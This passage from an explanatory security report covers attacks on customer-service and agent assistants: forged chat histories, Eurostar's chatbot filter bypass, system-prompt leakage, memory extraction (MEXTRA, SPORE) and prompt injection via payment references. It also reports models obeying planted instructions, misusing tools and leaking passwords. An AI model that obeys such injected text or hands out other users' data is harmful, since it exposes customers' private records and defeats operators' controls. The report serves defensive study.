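| | Hardened | 60 | 38 | 0 |
| | Strictest | 60 | 42 | 1 |
| Get code written | Basic | 98 | 59 | 10 |
| | Hardened | 62 | 38 | 0 |
| | Strictest | 24 | 15 | 0 |
| Misuse the notification tool | Basic | 30 | 48 | 37 |
| | Hardened | 40 | 67 | 38 |
| | Strictest | 60 | 71 | 37 |

The tests of forged system messages cover only OpenAI's five models because the Anthropic and Google models accept only one system message and return an error if a plugin sends another. This limit gives some protection, but the models still accept forged assistant messages.

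Kaya and colleagues put the overall gain from forging at three to eight times, but that range doesn't fit every result. With a hardened prompt, an ordinary message never got any code written, while a forged assistant message worked 38% of the time. For the notification tool, the average gain from a forged assistant message was less than twofold, mainly because the Google models already complied with ordinary user messages in every run.

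The strictest hardened system prompt cut the success rate of forged system messages from 98% to 24% for coding. It didn't help with the notification tool, where the rate rose from 30% to 60%. I wouldn't read much into the rise, since two of the five models account for it. GPT-4o went from no successes in ten runs to ten, and GPT-4.1 from one to ten.

 The safer conclusion is that hardening gave no protection.

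The likely reason is that a hardened prompt forbids tasks outside the chatbot's job, and posting notifications is part of its job. Only the channel and the content were wrong. Looking up Tom's account for somebody else would be the same kind of error, using a permitted tool with the wrong customer number, so a general warning in the bank's system prompt probably wouldn't prevent it. The researchers had more success using a language model to add specific rules to the tool's own instructions, such as which channel it may use. This cut attack success by 40% to 75%, but a substantial share of attacks still worked.

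Claude Sonnet 4 never revealed its system prompt or wrote code for the attacker. It also never misused the tool when the instruction came in a user message, but it did so in all 30 runs when the same instruction came in a forged assistant message.

All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier. The 2026 tests covered more resistant models but don't show how those models respond to a message forged to look like their own.

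### Customer reviews and leaked support conversations

A stranger can also get text into a chatbot's input without touching the history. Fifteen of the 17 plugins can copy text from the owner's website so that the chatbot can answer questions about it, and they don't separate the owner's text from what visitors have posted. Kaya and colleagues picked 100 online shops at random among users of the most popular plugin. Of these, 36 displayed customer reviews on their product pages, and 13 of their chatbots gave details from those reviews when asked. Anyone who can post a review on such a site can try an indirect prompt injection, and the planted text stays in the chatbot's store until somebody removes it. (Payment references give attackers a similar opening in banking.)

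Seven plugins made this worse by inserting the copied text in the system's role, which lost the protection that models already offer against instructions in tool output. In the simulated shop, the researchers planted a review containing an instruction to search the web for a rival brand and show the results. With the basic system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 followed it in nine runs out of ten when the software appended the review to the system prompt, and in one out of ten when the review arrived as tool output. For o4-mini, the figures were ten and zero.

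The team also built a filter that uses a language model to find the parts of a page where visitors post, so the owner can leave them out. On 30 pages from ten shops, it found the right parts with one false alarm and cost about five cents a page.

The researchers found real chatbots that were leaking email addresses and past customer service conversations. They blame how site owners load data into the chatbots, because the plugins have no tool for filtering out personal details. Securing the conversation history wouldn't prevent these leaks, because the chatbot draws the data from a store it uses for every visitor.

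The most popular plugin also exposed the raw results of tool calls in its network traffic. If an order lookup returned a home address and the model left it out of the answer, the visitor could still have read it in the traffic.

No one in the study used a forged history to obtain another customer's record. The researchers avoided testing tools that site owners had built, because doing so could have changed something on a live site. They found 42 chatbots with such tools in April 2025, and leaked descriptions suggested that the tools could look up orders, query databases and recover passwords. Whether a forged history would have exposed other customers' records through these tools depends on each tool's authorisation checks, which the researchers couldn't see.

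### Which developers fixed their plugins

The team reported history forging to the developers of all eight plugins in October 2024, and four replied within three days. By December, the developer of the most popular plugin had moved the history to its own server and hardened the system prompt templates, but the plugin's default tool instructions remained weak.

The developer of the second most popular plugin acknowledged the problem but left it in place, saying that some customers' workflows rely on changing messages. The plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forged message. The other six developers either didn't reply or hadn't fixed the flaw when the study came out.

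The one full repair covered about half of the affected sites. But the market was growing quickly, and the seven unrepaired plugins went from about 3,800 sites in August 2024 to about 5,700 by April 2025.

### Eurostar's chatbot

Larger companies make related mistakes. In 2025 Ross Donald of Pen Test Partners, a British security company, examined the public chatbot of Eurostar, which runs trains through the Channel Tunnel. *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes his findings in detail.

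Eurostar's chatbot had a safety filter that checked each new message. If the message passed, the server could attach a cryptographic signature, a code showing that the message had been checked. The browser sent the entire conversation history, including the signatures, with every turn, but the server verified only the signature on the latest message. Donald could therefore rewrite an earlier message and have it reach the model unchecked, as long as the new message was harmless and passed the filter.

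That gave him the underlying model's name and the system prompt. The prompt required answers in HTML, the code used to build web pages, and the chat window displayed whatever the model returned. Donald could therefore make the chatbot return his own HTML, which a real attacker could use to show a false link or run a script. The server also failed to verify conversation and message identifiers properly. These should have been long random codes, but the server accepted simple strings such as "1" or "hello".

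None of this gave him anyone else's data. In City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, a Eurostar spokesperson said that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that customer data was behind a login. Pen Test Partners said it had not tried to reach other users' conversations.

Pen Test Partners first reported the flaws to Eurostar on June 11, 2025 and got no answer for weeks. Eurostar had changed its reporting process in the meantime and lost track of the email. When the firm pressed the matter on LinkedIn, a Eurostar security executive suggested this could look like blackmail, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025). Willing reports that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing in December, but also quotes Donald as unsure whether Eurostar had fully fixed every issue.

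### Was it a vulnerability?

mldangelo, who works on Promptfoo, a tool for testing language models against attacks, argues in *Eurostar chatbot analysis* that most of what Donald reported wasn't a vulnerability. For mldangelo, a vulnerability requires that someone crosses a security boundary and that harm follows, such as access to another person's data. A public help chatbot with no tools can only produce text, so an attacker gains very little by getting past its filter. mldangelo accepts that the unfiltered HTML is a real bug, but rates it as minor because the script would run only in the attacker's own browser.

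| Finding | What Donald showed | What a leak of customer data would also have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest message checked | Edited messages reached the model | A chatbot with access to customer records |
| System prompt revealed | The prompt and the model's name | Something in the prompt that opens another system |
| Unfiltered HTML | HTML of his choosing in his own chat window | A way to display it to another customer or to staff |
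| Weak checks on identifiers | The server accepted made-up values | A server that loads stored chats by identifier alone |

The critic is right about customer data. Donald demonstrated no leak and described the issues as not "desperately serious". But calling the filter bypass ordinary model behaviour goes too far. Eurostar had built a control to keep certain text away from the model, and a visitor could switch it off by editing a request. The fault was in the server's code, and it would have been just as easy to exploit after Eurostar had connected the chatbot to bookings.

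The identifiers are the hardest finding to judge. If the server stored chats and returned them to anyone who supplied the right identifier, one customer could have read another's conversation or planted a script in it. Donald didn't test this, and mldangelo notes that trying to reach other users would have been outside the permitted scope, so the lack of a demonstrated leak is weak evidence that none was possible. If one was, Eurostar's statement suggests that the stored chats would have contained only what customers had typed.

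### What a leaked system prompt gives an attacker

Both Donald and Kaya's team used forged messages to obtain system prompts. How useful a prompt is to an attacker depends on what the operator has put in it. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software risks, describes the worst case, in which the prompt contains a password or key for another system. An attacker who reads the prompt can then use that system directly, without the chatbot.

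A prompt can help an attacker even if it contains no passwords. In one of OWASP's examples, a bank writes its daily transaction limit and maximum loan amount into the prompt. If only the model enforces those limits, an attacker who reads the prompt knows which limits to try to bypass. A prompt may also name the assistant's tools and the user roles that have extra permissions. The medical clerk's prompt included the current patient's ID, which would help someone pretend that a new session had begun.

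Most of the prompts that Kaya and colleagues extracted were much less interesting. About 31% were exact copies of templates that the plugin's developer supplies to its customers, and customers who changed a template typically added a name, a tone of voice or the company's address. An attacker could have guessed much of this without forging anything. As mldangelo points out, some AI companies publish their prompts, including Anthropic for its consumer apps.

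OWASP advises operators not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. People who chat with an assistant for long enough can work out most of its rules from its answers. Operators should therefore keep passwords out of the prompt and use ordinary software to enforce limits. In OWASP's view, if a bank's prompt leaks a rule about who may see which account, the bigger problem is that the bank was relying on the model to check authorisation.

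### Keeping the history on the server, or signing it

The simplest fix for forged histories is to keep the history on the server. The browser sends only the new message and a conversation identifier, and the server adds the message to its own copy under the role "user". Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025) describes an attack that exploited client-supplied histories and worked on most leading AI systems. Services that kept the history themselves were not exposed to this attack.

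The server still has to check that the conversation belongs to the logged-in user. Otherwise an attacker who can no longer forge a history may be able to request someone else's by changing the identifier. That would be worse for Calder than the original flaw, because Ines could open Tom's chat rather than only deceive the assistant in her own session.

If an operator wants to leave the history in the browser, it can sign every message, as both Microsoft and Kaya and colleagues suggest. One sound way to do this is to compute each signature from a secret key k that never leaves the server:

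sᵢ = Sign(k; c, rᵢ, mᵢ, sᵢ₋₁)

Here c is the conversation's identifier, rᵢ is the role of message i, mᵢ is its text, and sᵢ₋₁ is the signature on the message before it. When the history comes back, the server recomputes every signature and rejects the request if any differs. An attacker who edits the text or changes "user" to "system" would need a new signature, which they can't produce without the key. Including c stops them from pasting in messages from another conversation, provided the server ties c to the login. Including sᵢ₋₁ stops them from removing or reordering messages in the middle.

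Eurostar had signatures, but its server checked only the last one. Checking all of them would still not be enough, because a visitor can cut off the end of the history and the remaining signatures will still be valid. An attacker could remove a refusal this way and try again, with no trace of the refusal in the model's input. To prevent this, the server has to record how far each conversation has got, which removes much of the convenience of keeping the history in the browser. Storing the whole history on the server avoids the problem but gives the operator another copy of what its customers have said.

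Either repair fails if the operator's own code puts untrusted text in a message role with high authority. In another guide, Microsoft tells developers never to put untrusted input in system messages, and it classes user, assistant and tool messages as untrusted. If a bank copied each customer's chosen display name into its system prompt, customers could write in the system's role even if the bank signed the result.

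### False histories in ordinary messages

A customer can also describe a false history in an ordinary message. They might claim that the assistant just confirmed their identity, or paste in an invented exchange formatted like a real one. The server will correctly store or sign this as a user message, because the customer did send it. To reject the false history, the model has to give the user label more weight than the content, but Ye and colleagues found that models often go by the style of the text instead.

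The user-message results from the simulated shop give a rough idea of the risk that remains once the history is secured. With a hardened prompt, ordinary messages never extracted the system prompt or any code, but they still led to misuse of the notification tool in 38% of runs. The rate was zero for OpenAI's models and 100% for Google's, so securing the history would have greatly helped a shop using OpenAI's models but made no difference to one using Google's.

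A genuine history can also contain a false statement. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026), a paper on protecting conversation histories, points out that authentication can confirm that a history is what the system stored, but not that its content is true. If someone persuades Calder's assistant to write that it is now speaking to Tom Reeve, the server will save that sentence as a real assistant message and send it back to the model with every later question. The bank's login record would still show that the customer is Ines.

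## Extracting other users' requests from an agent's long-term memory

Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, tested memory extraction on agents that keep one long-term memory for all their users. They recovered 50 of the 200 requests stored by a medical-records agent and 26 of the 200 stored by a shopping agent. The attack doesn't work if each user has a separate memory, as in ChatGPT and Claude, but researchers have since found another way to access separate memories.

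### Why an agent keeps old requests

An agent often does better on a task if it can see how it handled a similar one. In the agents that Wang and colleagues tested, each memory entry is therefore a pair: a past request qᵢ and the solution sᵢ that the agent produced for it, such as a piece of code or a series of clicks. When a new request q arrives, software compares it with every stored request, using a similarity score f(q, qᵢ), and retrieves the k entries that score highest:

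E(q, M) = {(qᵢ, sᵢ) in M : f(q, qᵢ) is among the k highest scores}

Here M is the whole memory. The model then receives the system prompt, the retrieved entries and the new request, and uses the entries as worked examples. If its solution runs successfully, the agent may add the new request to the memory.

There are two common ways to score similarity. Edit distance counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, so it depends on spelling and length. Cosine similarity depends on meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For vectors a and b, the score is

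cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

and it reaches 1 when they point the same way. "I've lost my card" and "My debit card is missing" are far apart by edit distance but close by cosine similarity.

Suppose Calder Bank keeps all its customers' requests in one memory, with k = 2, and Ines asks why she paid an overdraft fee. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Customer | Stored request | Similarity to Ines's question |
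|---|---|---|
| Tom Reeve | Refund the overdraft fee I got when my wages came late | 0.82 |
| Mei Tan | Raise my overdraft limit until my sick pay starts | 0.67 |
| Priya Nair | Pay my divorce lawyer £900 a month | 0.31 |
| Owen Hart | Block the card I left at the clinic | 0.24 |
| Luis Ortega | Order euros for my trip to Lisbon | 0.19 |

The software retrieves Tom's and Mei's requests. The model can now use how it handled Tom's fee to help answer Ines, without mentioning him or Mei. But Tom's late wages and Mei's sick leave are now part of the model's input in Ines's session. An authorisation check on account lookups would not have prevented this, because the software retrieved the requests before the model began its answer, and the model never requested a lookup.

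If Ines can get the assistant to repeat its examples, she will learn two customers' requests. Getting all five would take at least three questions, and probably more, because the results overlap. For example, if her second question brought back Mei's request again along with Priya's, she would have four results but only three different requests.

### The MEXTRA attack

Wang and colleagues call their attack MEXTRA, short for memory extraction. The attacker can only send requests to the agent and see its outputs. At the basic level, the attacker knows what the agent is for, such as answering questions about health records, but nothing about how it works. At the advanced level, the attacker has also worked out by experiment which similarity score the agent uses.

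The software retrieves some memory entries for every request, so an attacker doesn't need to do anything extra to trigger retrieval. The attacking request then has to direct the model to those entries and get it to output them.

Getting an agent to reveal earlier requests is hard because they sit among tool descriptions, instructions and other text. When the researchers asked the medical agent to repeat everything, it summarized part of its system prompt. The attacking request therefore has to single out the earlier requests and give them priority over the agent's normal task.

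The output also has to take a form the agent can produce. The shopping agent only searches and clicks, so the researchers had it enter the old requests in the shop's search box, where they could read them. The medical agent writes and runs code, so they had it return the requests as the code's answer.

The medical agent, EHRAgent, lets clinicians question electronic health records in everyday language. Its stored requests came from a dataset built on real hospital records. The shopping agent worked in a simulated shop, and its memory held requests for Amazon products. Both agents ran on GPT-4o, and each stored 200 requests. The researchers had GPT-4 write 30 attack requests for each agent and ran each one up to three times if it didn't fully succeed at first.

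The medical agent output every entry it had retrieved in response to 83% of the attacking requests, and the shopping agent did so for 87%. Different requests often retrieved the same entries, which limited the attack. Thirty requests to the medical agent retrieved four entries each, or 120 in total, but these included only 55 distinct entries, of which the attack recovered 50. The shopping agent retrieves three entries per request, and its 90 retrieved entries included only 27 distinct ones.

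GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might refuse more of these requests. But it would still have other users' requests in its input, because ordinary software puts them there.

The medical result also shows that these leaks can expose people who don't use the agent, because the clinicians' requests contained private facts about patients.

### What changes the size of the leak

The researchers varied the agents' settings one at a time. The table gives the number of requests recovered at each end of each setting's range. Unless otherwise noted in the row, the memory holds 200 requests and the attacker makes 30 attempts. The medical agent normally uses edit distance with k = 4, and the shopping agent uses cosine similarity with k = 3.

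| What changes | Medical-records agent | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Memory grows from 50 to 500 requests | 31 → 59 | 18 → 34 |
| k rises from 1 to 5 | 8 → 59 | 11 → 32 |
| Cosine similarity gives way to edit distance | 20 → 50 | 26 → 46 |
| Attempts rise from 10 to 50 | 26 → 63 | 16 → 32 |

A larger memory leaks more requests but a smaller share of what it holds. For the medical agent, the share fell from 62% to 12% as the memory grew, partly because 30 attempts that retrieve four entries each (k = 4) can return at most 120. The number of requests recovered was still rising steadily at 50 attempts, so a persistent attacker will get more.

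The choice of similarity score made a large difference, probably because GPT-4 wrote attacking requests that differed in wording but meant much the same thing. Edit distance retrieves different entries for such requests, while cosine similarity tends to retrieve the same ones.

An attacker who knows which score the agent uses to retrieve entries can tailor requests to extract more of them. When the shopping agent used cosine similarity, the researchers added a different topic, such as a type of product, to each request. Over 50 attempts, the number of different entries the agent retrieved rose from 35 to 84. The number the researchers recovered rose only from 32 to 49, perhaps because the added topic made the model less likely to follow the instruction to output the entries. When the medical agent used edit distance, they varied the length of their requests and recovered 72 entries instead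 of 63.

Llama 3 70B leaked 17 shopping requests, compared with 26 for GPT-4o, because it was less capable of doing the shopping tasks at all. It completed only 8% of its ordinary shopping tasks, compared with about 40% for GPT-4o.

### Questions that build on earlier answers

MEXTRA's requests are ready before the attack begins. *ADAM*, a paper from 2026, describes an attack that chooses each question in light of the earlier answers. It estimates what kinds of data the memory holds and uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to decide what to ask next. If the possible outcomes have probabilities pᵢ, the entropy in bits is

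H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For example, if an attacker thinks a question to Calder's assistant is equally likely to bring back entries on any of four topics, the entropy is 2 bits. If they are 97% sure of one topic and give the other three 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits, and they will probably learn little from the answer. An attacker guided by entropy avoids asking about parts of the memory they already know, where MEXTRA wasted most of its attempts.

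*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents that learn from use, describes the process as systematically mapping the memory's contents. *ADAM*'s abstract reports attack success rates of up to 100%, well above those of earlier attacks, but doesn't state whether the rate is a share of questions, sessions or stored records. The figure therefore can't be compared with MEXTRA's 25%, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the attack extracted everything in a memory.

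### Separate memory for each customer

Calder can prevent all of these attacks by recording whose request each entry is and searching only the entries that belong to the logged-in customer. If u is the customer number from the login, the software replaces the memory M with

Mᵤ = {(qᵢ, sᵢ) in M : entry i belongs to u}

and then ranks the entries as before. Ines's question is compared only with her own earlier requests. Tom's request never gets a score, so no wording of the question can bring it back. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their agents had no such separation, and that adding it would limit what an attacker could reach.

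The best-known consumer assistants already work this way. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to the user's account. Mem0, a memory service that developers can add to their own agents, keeps everyone's entries in the same database but filters each search by user, agent, session and application. The paper's descriptions come from the companies' own documentation. If they are accurate, MEXTRA's results don't show how much one ChatGPT user could learn about another.

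The results apply instead to operators who build a shared memory themselves. The number of such operators is unclear. Wang and colleagues tested research agents, and neither they nor Gao and colleagues name a commercial product that pools its customers' requests. Wang and colleagues note that agent frameworks have no standard way to separate users, so developers must think to do it themselves. The closest real cases are the website chatbots that Kaya and colleagues found leaking past support conversations.

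A service such as Mem0 also depends on the operator's code to supply the right customer number. If a developer leaves the number out, or lets the model copy it from the chat, Calder's lookup will work for any ID, as the medical clerk's did in the red-teaming competition.

Separating customers' memories leaves the assistant with fewer examples to work from. A new customer's memory is empty, and even a regular customer may never have asked anything similar before. Neither study measured how much this worsens an agent's performance. For a bank the loss is probably modest, since staff could write a set of examples that contain nobody's data and share them with every customer.

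Giving each user a separate memory also doesn't always protect the people whose data it holds. If each clinician has their own memory, one clinician can't extract another's requests. But a question about one patient may still retrieve an entry about another of that clinician's patients, and the agent might mention it in a letter or report.

### Reaching a separate memory through a tool

Gao and colleagues developed an attack called SPORE that extracts an assistant's memory of a user without breaking the separation between users. The attacker runs an outside tool that the assistant uses, rather than logging in as another customer. While working for the user, the assistant sends the memory to that tool.

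The attack relies on two features of many agents. Their software automatically searches the memory whenever new text arrives, including a reply from a tool. The agent may also include what it retrieves in its next tool call. For example, a medical AI assistant might pass on a patient's condition to book an appointment.

SPORE has three stages:

1. The tool's first reply contains an instruction to call the tool again and pass on what is in the model's context. This stays in the context for the rest of the task.
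2. Each later reply contains only a topic. The software retrieves the entries closest to that topic, and the agent sends them to the tool. The tool then picks a new topic as far as possible from the entries it already has.
3. Agent frameworks commonly stop after five to 20 tool calls per question. Just before the limit, the tool leaves a further instruction that restarts the process later, either in the current session or in long-term memory.

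Much of SPORE's success comes from separating the instruction from the topic. Earlier attacks put both in the same message. The software then calculates the similarity score from the whole message, so the unchanging instruction keeps leading the search back towards the same entries. When the researchers adapted MEXTRA to work through a tool, it recovered 3.0% of the records. The best of the earlier methods recovered 30.0%.

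They tested SPORE on memories containing 200 records each, taken from either doctor-patient conversations or everyday personal conversations. The table shows the percentage of records recovered from agents running on GPT-5-mini.

| How often the victim's assistant uses the tool | Medical conversations | Personal conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 200 times | 80.0 | 57.5 |
| 20 times, with unrelated questions after each use | 47.0 | 44.0 |
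| Once, followed by 200 everyday questions in new sessions | 76.5 | 69.0 |

The result in the last row, which looks the most alarming, came from everyday questions on the same subject as the entry that the tool had planted in long-term memory, so the software often retrieved that entry. When the questions were only loosely related to that subject, the attack on medical conversations recovered 42.0%.

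The researchers also ran SPORE on Dify and Coze, two commercial platforms for building agents, with Mem0 as the memory. SPORE recovered 29.5% to 67.5% of the records, depending on the platform and the situation. The researchers used their own agents and test data, so no real customer was involved.

These figures assume that the attacker has already got a tool into the victim's assistant. Gao and colleagues imagine a developer who offers a useful tool through a public marketplace and changes its behaviour once people have adopted it. The attacker needs no inside knowledge of the agent or its memory, but can practise on the agent from an ordinary account. This is plausible for a general assistant to which people add tools they choose themselves. It is much less plausible for a bank whose assistant uses only the bank's own functions, though a bank might well connect an outside service for exchange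 rates or addresses.

A tool that serves many customers can collect data from each of them as they use it. If the agent also passes on a login token that identifies the user, an attacker can sort the stolen records by name.

Some victims might notice failed answers, but they would have little reason to connect them with data theft. In the test with 200 uses, only 61.5% of the questions got a proper answer, and the rest ended in an error or a reply that didn't address the question.

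Defences that depend on the model helped only in part. SPORE recovered 80.0% of the medical records without either defence, 32.5% when the system prompt warned against sending out private data, and 54.0% when a second model checked the tool's replies for planted instructions. Gao and colleagues recommend, but did not test, sorting memory entries by sensitivity and having ordinary software limit which kinds each tool may receive. An exchange-rate service needs a currency and an amount, so it would never get a request about a divorce lawyer. The limits would barely affect such simple tools, but a tool that needs to know a lot about the customer would either work less well or remain a risk. A stricter approach is to track who owns each piece of data as it moves through the system.

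Similar attacks send a user's own memory to a stranger. Tencent's *Why AI Agent’s Memory Becomes Attacker’s Data Goldmine* (2026) describes web pages with hidden instructions that make an agent do this. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), Zhang and Pei built the behaviour into the model, which an attacker would then offer for download.

### Removing personal details before storage

Calder could remove private details from each request before storing it, so that an attacker couldn't extract them from the memory. Tom's request about his late wages could be shortened to "Refund an overdraft fee". This would still be a good example for the assistant, since the steps for refunding a fee are the same for everybody. Owen's request could become "Block a lost card", with no mention of the clinic.

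Wang and colleagues suggest this kind of cleaning but did not test it, and they warn that cleaned entries may be less useful as examples. The loss would depend on the task. A medical agent's code for finding patients on a certain drug, for example, needs a drug name, although a placeholder might do. Cleaning software can also miss details that identify someone indirectly, such as a rare illness in a small town.

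*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the related idea of storing a summary in place of the user's words. The researchers planted three random codes in each of 500 sets of past chats, then tried to get the agent to reveal the codes. They also asked ordinary questions that the agent could answer only if it remembered the user.

| What the memory stores | Codes recovered, Gemma 3 12B | Questions answered, Gemma 3 12B | Codes recovered, GPT-4o-mini | Questions answered, GPT-4o-mini |
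|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own words | 73% | 57% | 70% | 59% |
| Key facts | 29% | 52% | 28% | 54% |
| One sentence per session | 27% | 50% | 2% | 52% |

Storing only key facts cut the leak by about 60% and lowered the share of correct answers by about five percentage points. These results probably overstate the method's benefit, because the test used random codes as the secrets. A summary is likely to drop a meaningless code, but it would keep a fact like Mei's sick leave. Chen and colleagues accept that their codes are unlike the information people want to protect.

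In the same experiment, raising k from 1 to 6 with the users' own words in memory increased Gemma's correct answers from 46% to 66%, but it also increased the share of codes recovered from 47% to about 90%. Lowering k to limit leaks therefore also makes the assistant remember less. When the memory held summaries instead, k made almost no difference to the leak.

### Decoy entries

The other defences limit what an attacker can reach. *MemPot* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) is meant to detect attacks in progress by adding decoys, fake entries that contain no private data. Decoys make up 4% of the memory in the tests on stored requests. An optimisation process places them where an attacker's wide-ranging questions are likely to retrieve them and an ordinary user's questions are not.

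One decoy proves nothing, since an honest customer may hit one by chance. The software therefore adds up evidence over a whole series of questions. For each question it calculates

r = (number of decoys retrieved) / (number of real entries retrieved)

with a small constant in both parts to avoid dividing by zero, and it multiplies the ratios together as the chat goes on. The thresholds come from a statistical test that Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s. If α is the acceptable rate of false alarms and β the acceptable rate of missed attackers, the software blocks the user when the product reaches

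A = (1 − β) / α

With both rates at 10%, A is 9. If a question retrieves four entries and three of them are decoys, r is about 3, so two such questions in a row bring the product to about 9, the threshold for blocking the user. If only one of the four is a decoy, r is about 1/3, and after two questions the product is about 1/9, the level at which the test treats the user as honest.

The researchers ran MEXTRA and other attacks against the same two kinds of agent as Wang and colleagues. With the alarm set so that 1% of honest users would trigger it, MemPot caught 81% to 97% of MEXTRA attacks on the medical agent, depending on the version of the attack, and 94% to 100% on the shopping agent. A detector that used a language model to judge each question separately caught at most 30%. This makes sense because each of MEXTRA's questions can look harmless on its own.

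The shopping agent's success rate fell only slightly, from 44.6% to 43.8%, and the decoys added no delay. False alarms would be a bigger problem for a bank. If 100,000 customers used Calder's assistant in a month, a 1% false-alarm rate would block about 1,000 honest people. The tests also used a language model to imitate honest users, and real customers may be less predictable.

Decoys also reveal an attack only after some data has leaked. At the 10% setting, the software needed an average of two to eight questions to identify a MEXTRA attack on the medical agent. Eight questions at four entries each make 32 retrievals, and most of those could be real requests. An attacker with several accounts might stop before triggering the alarm in each one. MemPot also needs samples of earlier attacks to place the decoys, and it was less effective against an attack that uses only natural-sounding questions.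 On a large collection of medical conversations, it caught 42% of those attacks at the 1% setting. Decoys therefore make most sense for a store that an operator has to share, such as a common document index, and are a poor substitute for separate memories.

### Deleting every copy

If Tom asks Calder to forget his request about the overdraft fee, the bank has to find every entry derived from it. An assistant that summarises old chats may have recorded in a summary that his wages were late, and deleting the original message does not remove that detail from the summary.

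In 50 of their sets of chats, with key-fact summaries in use, Chen and colleagues deleted the original text that contained a code and then tried again to extract it. They still recovered 21% of the codes with Gemma and 22% with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 21% and 20% without any deletion, so deleting the original made no difference to the copies in the summaries.

Three other methods reduced the figure to zero. The software could rewrite the summary from the cleaned text, remove the code from both the original and the summary, or replace it in both with a mark showing that something had been removed. All three require the operator to keep a record of which summaries came from which messages. They should make the assistant only slightly less useful, because it loses only what the customer wanted it to lose, but Chen and colleagues didn't measure this.

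A zero in this test means nobody recovered the exact code. The researchers did not look for traces in embeddings and caches, or for paraphrases, which matter more for a fact such as late wages than for a code. Deleting a memory entry also does not remove the chat transcript, which Calder may store in a separate system and which a software bug can show to the wrong customer.

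## Instructions hidden in bank transactions and customer forms

An attacker can use indirect prompt injection to reach a customer's data without opening the assistant. Researchers have tested such attacks on a simulated bank agent, the assistants of two real banks, and Salesforce's customer-records software.

### How a payment reference can cause a leak

Suppose a stranger sends Ines Duarte one penny and types an instruction into the payment reference, which Calder Bank stores with the amount and date. A week later, Ines asks the assistant what has come into her account. The model requests her transactions through a tool call. The bank's software confirms that they are hers and returns the list, including the stranger's text. If the model follows the instruction, it does so with Ines's access. It might then send out her balance in an email, in a web address in its answer, or in the reference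 of a new payment to the stranger.

Every check correctly passes, because Ines is logged in, her question is harmless, and she is allowed to see her own transactions. Unlike in the medical clerk's case, an authorisation check doesn't help here, because nobody asks for another customer's record. The stranger needs only Ines's account details, which people give out to get paid.

### The AgentDojo bank

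In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) measured how often this kind of attack works on a fictitious bank's agent. They used AgentDojo, a test environment that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024. AgentDojo has simulated tools and data, a set of ordinary user tasks and a set of attacker's goals, and it reserves certain places in the data for planted text. It covers office work, workplace chat, travel and banking. The banking part has 11 tools and 16 tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, adding up a month's spending, or returning the difference to a friend after a shared dinner.

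AgentDojo's original leak scenarios covered only data in a source that the attacker controlled, such as a security code in an email. Alizadeh and colleagues targeted any data the agent had seen during its task, including the customer's address, balance and password.

The researchers wrote the planted text as an urgent note from the customer, telling the agent to email certain details to an outside address before continuing its task. Early trials showed that models reacted strongly to the word "password", so the researchers wrote four versions. One asked for the balance and address, one for the password alone, and two for the password together with one or two other details. Combining the four versions with 16 tasks gave 64 scenarios, which they ran on six models. They assumed the attacker knows how the agent retrieves its data, which they acknowledge is unusual for a real product.

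Most models leaked some data in around 20% of scenarios, and Llama 4 did so in 40%. These are averages, and the rates differed widely between the four versions of the planted text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked data in 93% of the tasks when the planted text did not mention a password, and in none when the text was a request for the password alone.

Most models also completed fewer tasks under attack, with completion rates falling by 15 to 50 percentage points. AgentDojo counts a task as completed under attack only if the agent also does nothing harmful, so part of this drop is the successful attacks counted a second time. GPT-4o completed 87.5% of its tasks without an attack and 79.7% with one, a difference of five scenarios out of 64. The attack also succeeded in five scenarios (7.8%), so the entire drop may come from the scenarios in which GPT-4o leaked data.

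Planted text succeeded more often when it included the customer's name. In a separate comparison on GPT-4o, the success rate was 12.7% with no names, 15.8% with the customer's correct name, and 16.8% when the text also named the right model. A wrong name lowered the rate slightly. Someone who makes a bank transfer normally knows the recipient's name, so a payment reference is a good place for an attacker to plant this kind of text.

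### Why passwords leaked less often

Of the six models, only Llama 4 ever complied when the planted text requested just the password. Alizadeh and colleagues think the likely cause is safety training, in which developers train models to refuse certain kinds of request. The refusals support this, since they cited the security risk of sharing a password. Requests for an address or a balance don't trigger the same response, because assistants routinely give customers these details.

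Asking for other details along with the password raised the success rate, but the researchers counted an attack as successful if any private detail leaked, even if the model revealed the balance and withheld the password. They therefore also measured how often the password itself leaked. When the request included one other detail, GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the password in 18.75% of tasks and Llama 4 in 12.5%, and the other four models never did. When it included two other details, every model except the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo versions leaked the password at least some of the time.

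The researchers suggest that ordinary items in a request dilute the warning signs of a sensitive one. Asking for a password alone looks like theft, but asking for a city, a balance and a password looks more like filling in a form. Later tests with card numbers, passport numbers and other sensitive details followed the same pattern. But each percentage for a single model and version is based on 16 tasks, so 18.75% means three leaked passwords. GPT-3.5 Turbo also leaked passwords when the request included one extra detail but not when it included two, which the dilution theory doesn't explain.

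A well-run bank would prevent this leak by storing passwords only in a scrambled form that nobody can read back, and by keeping even that away from the assistant. Addresses and balances are harder to protect because the assistant needs them to answer customers' questions, and a fraudster could use them to impersonate the bank convincingly.

### From 16 tasks to 48

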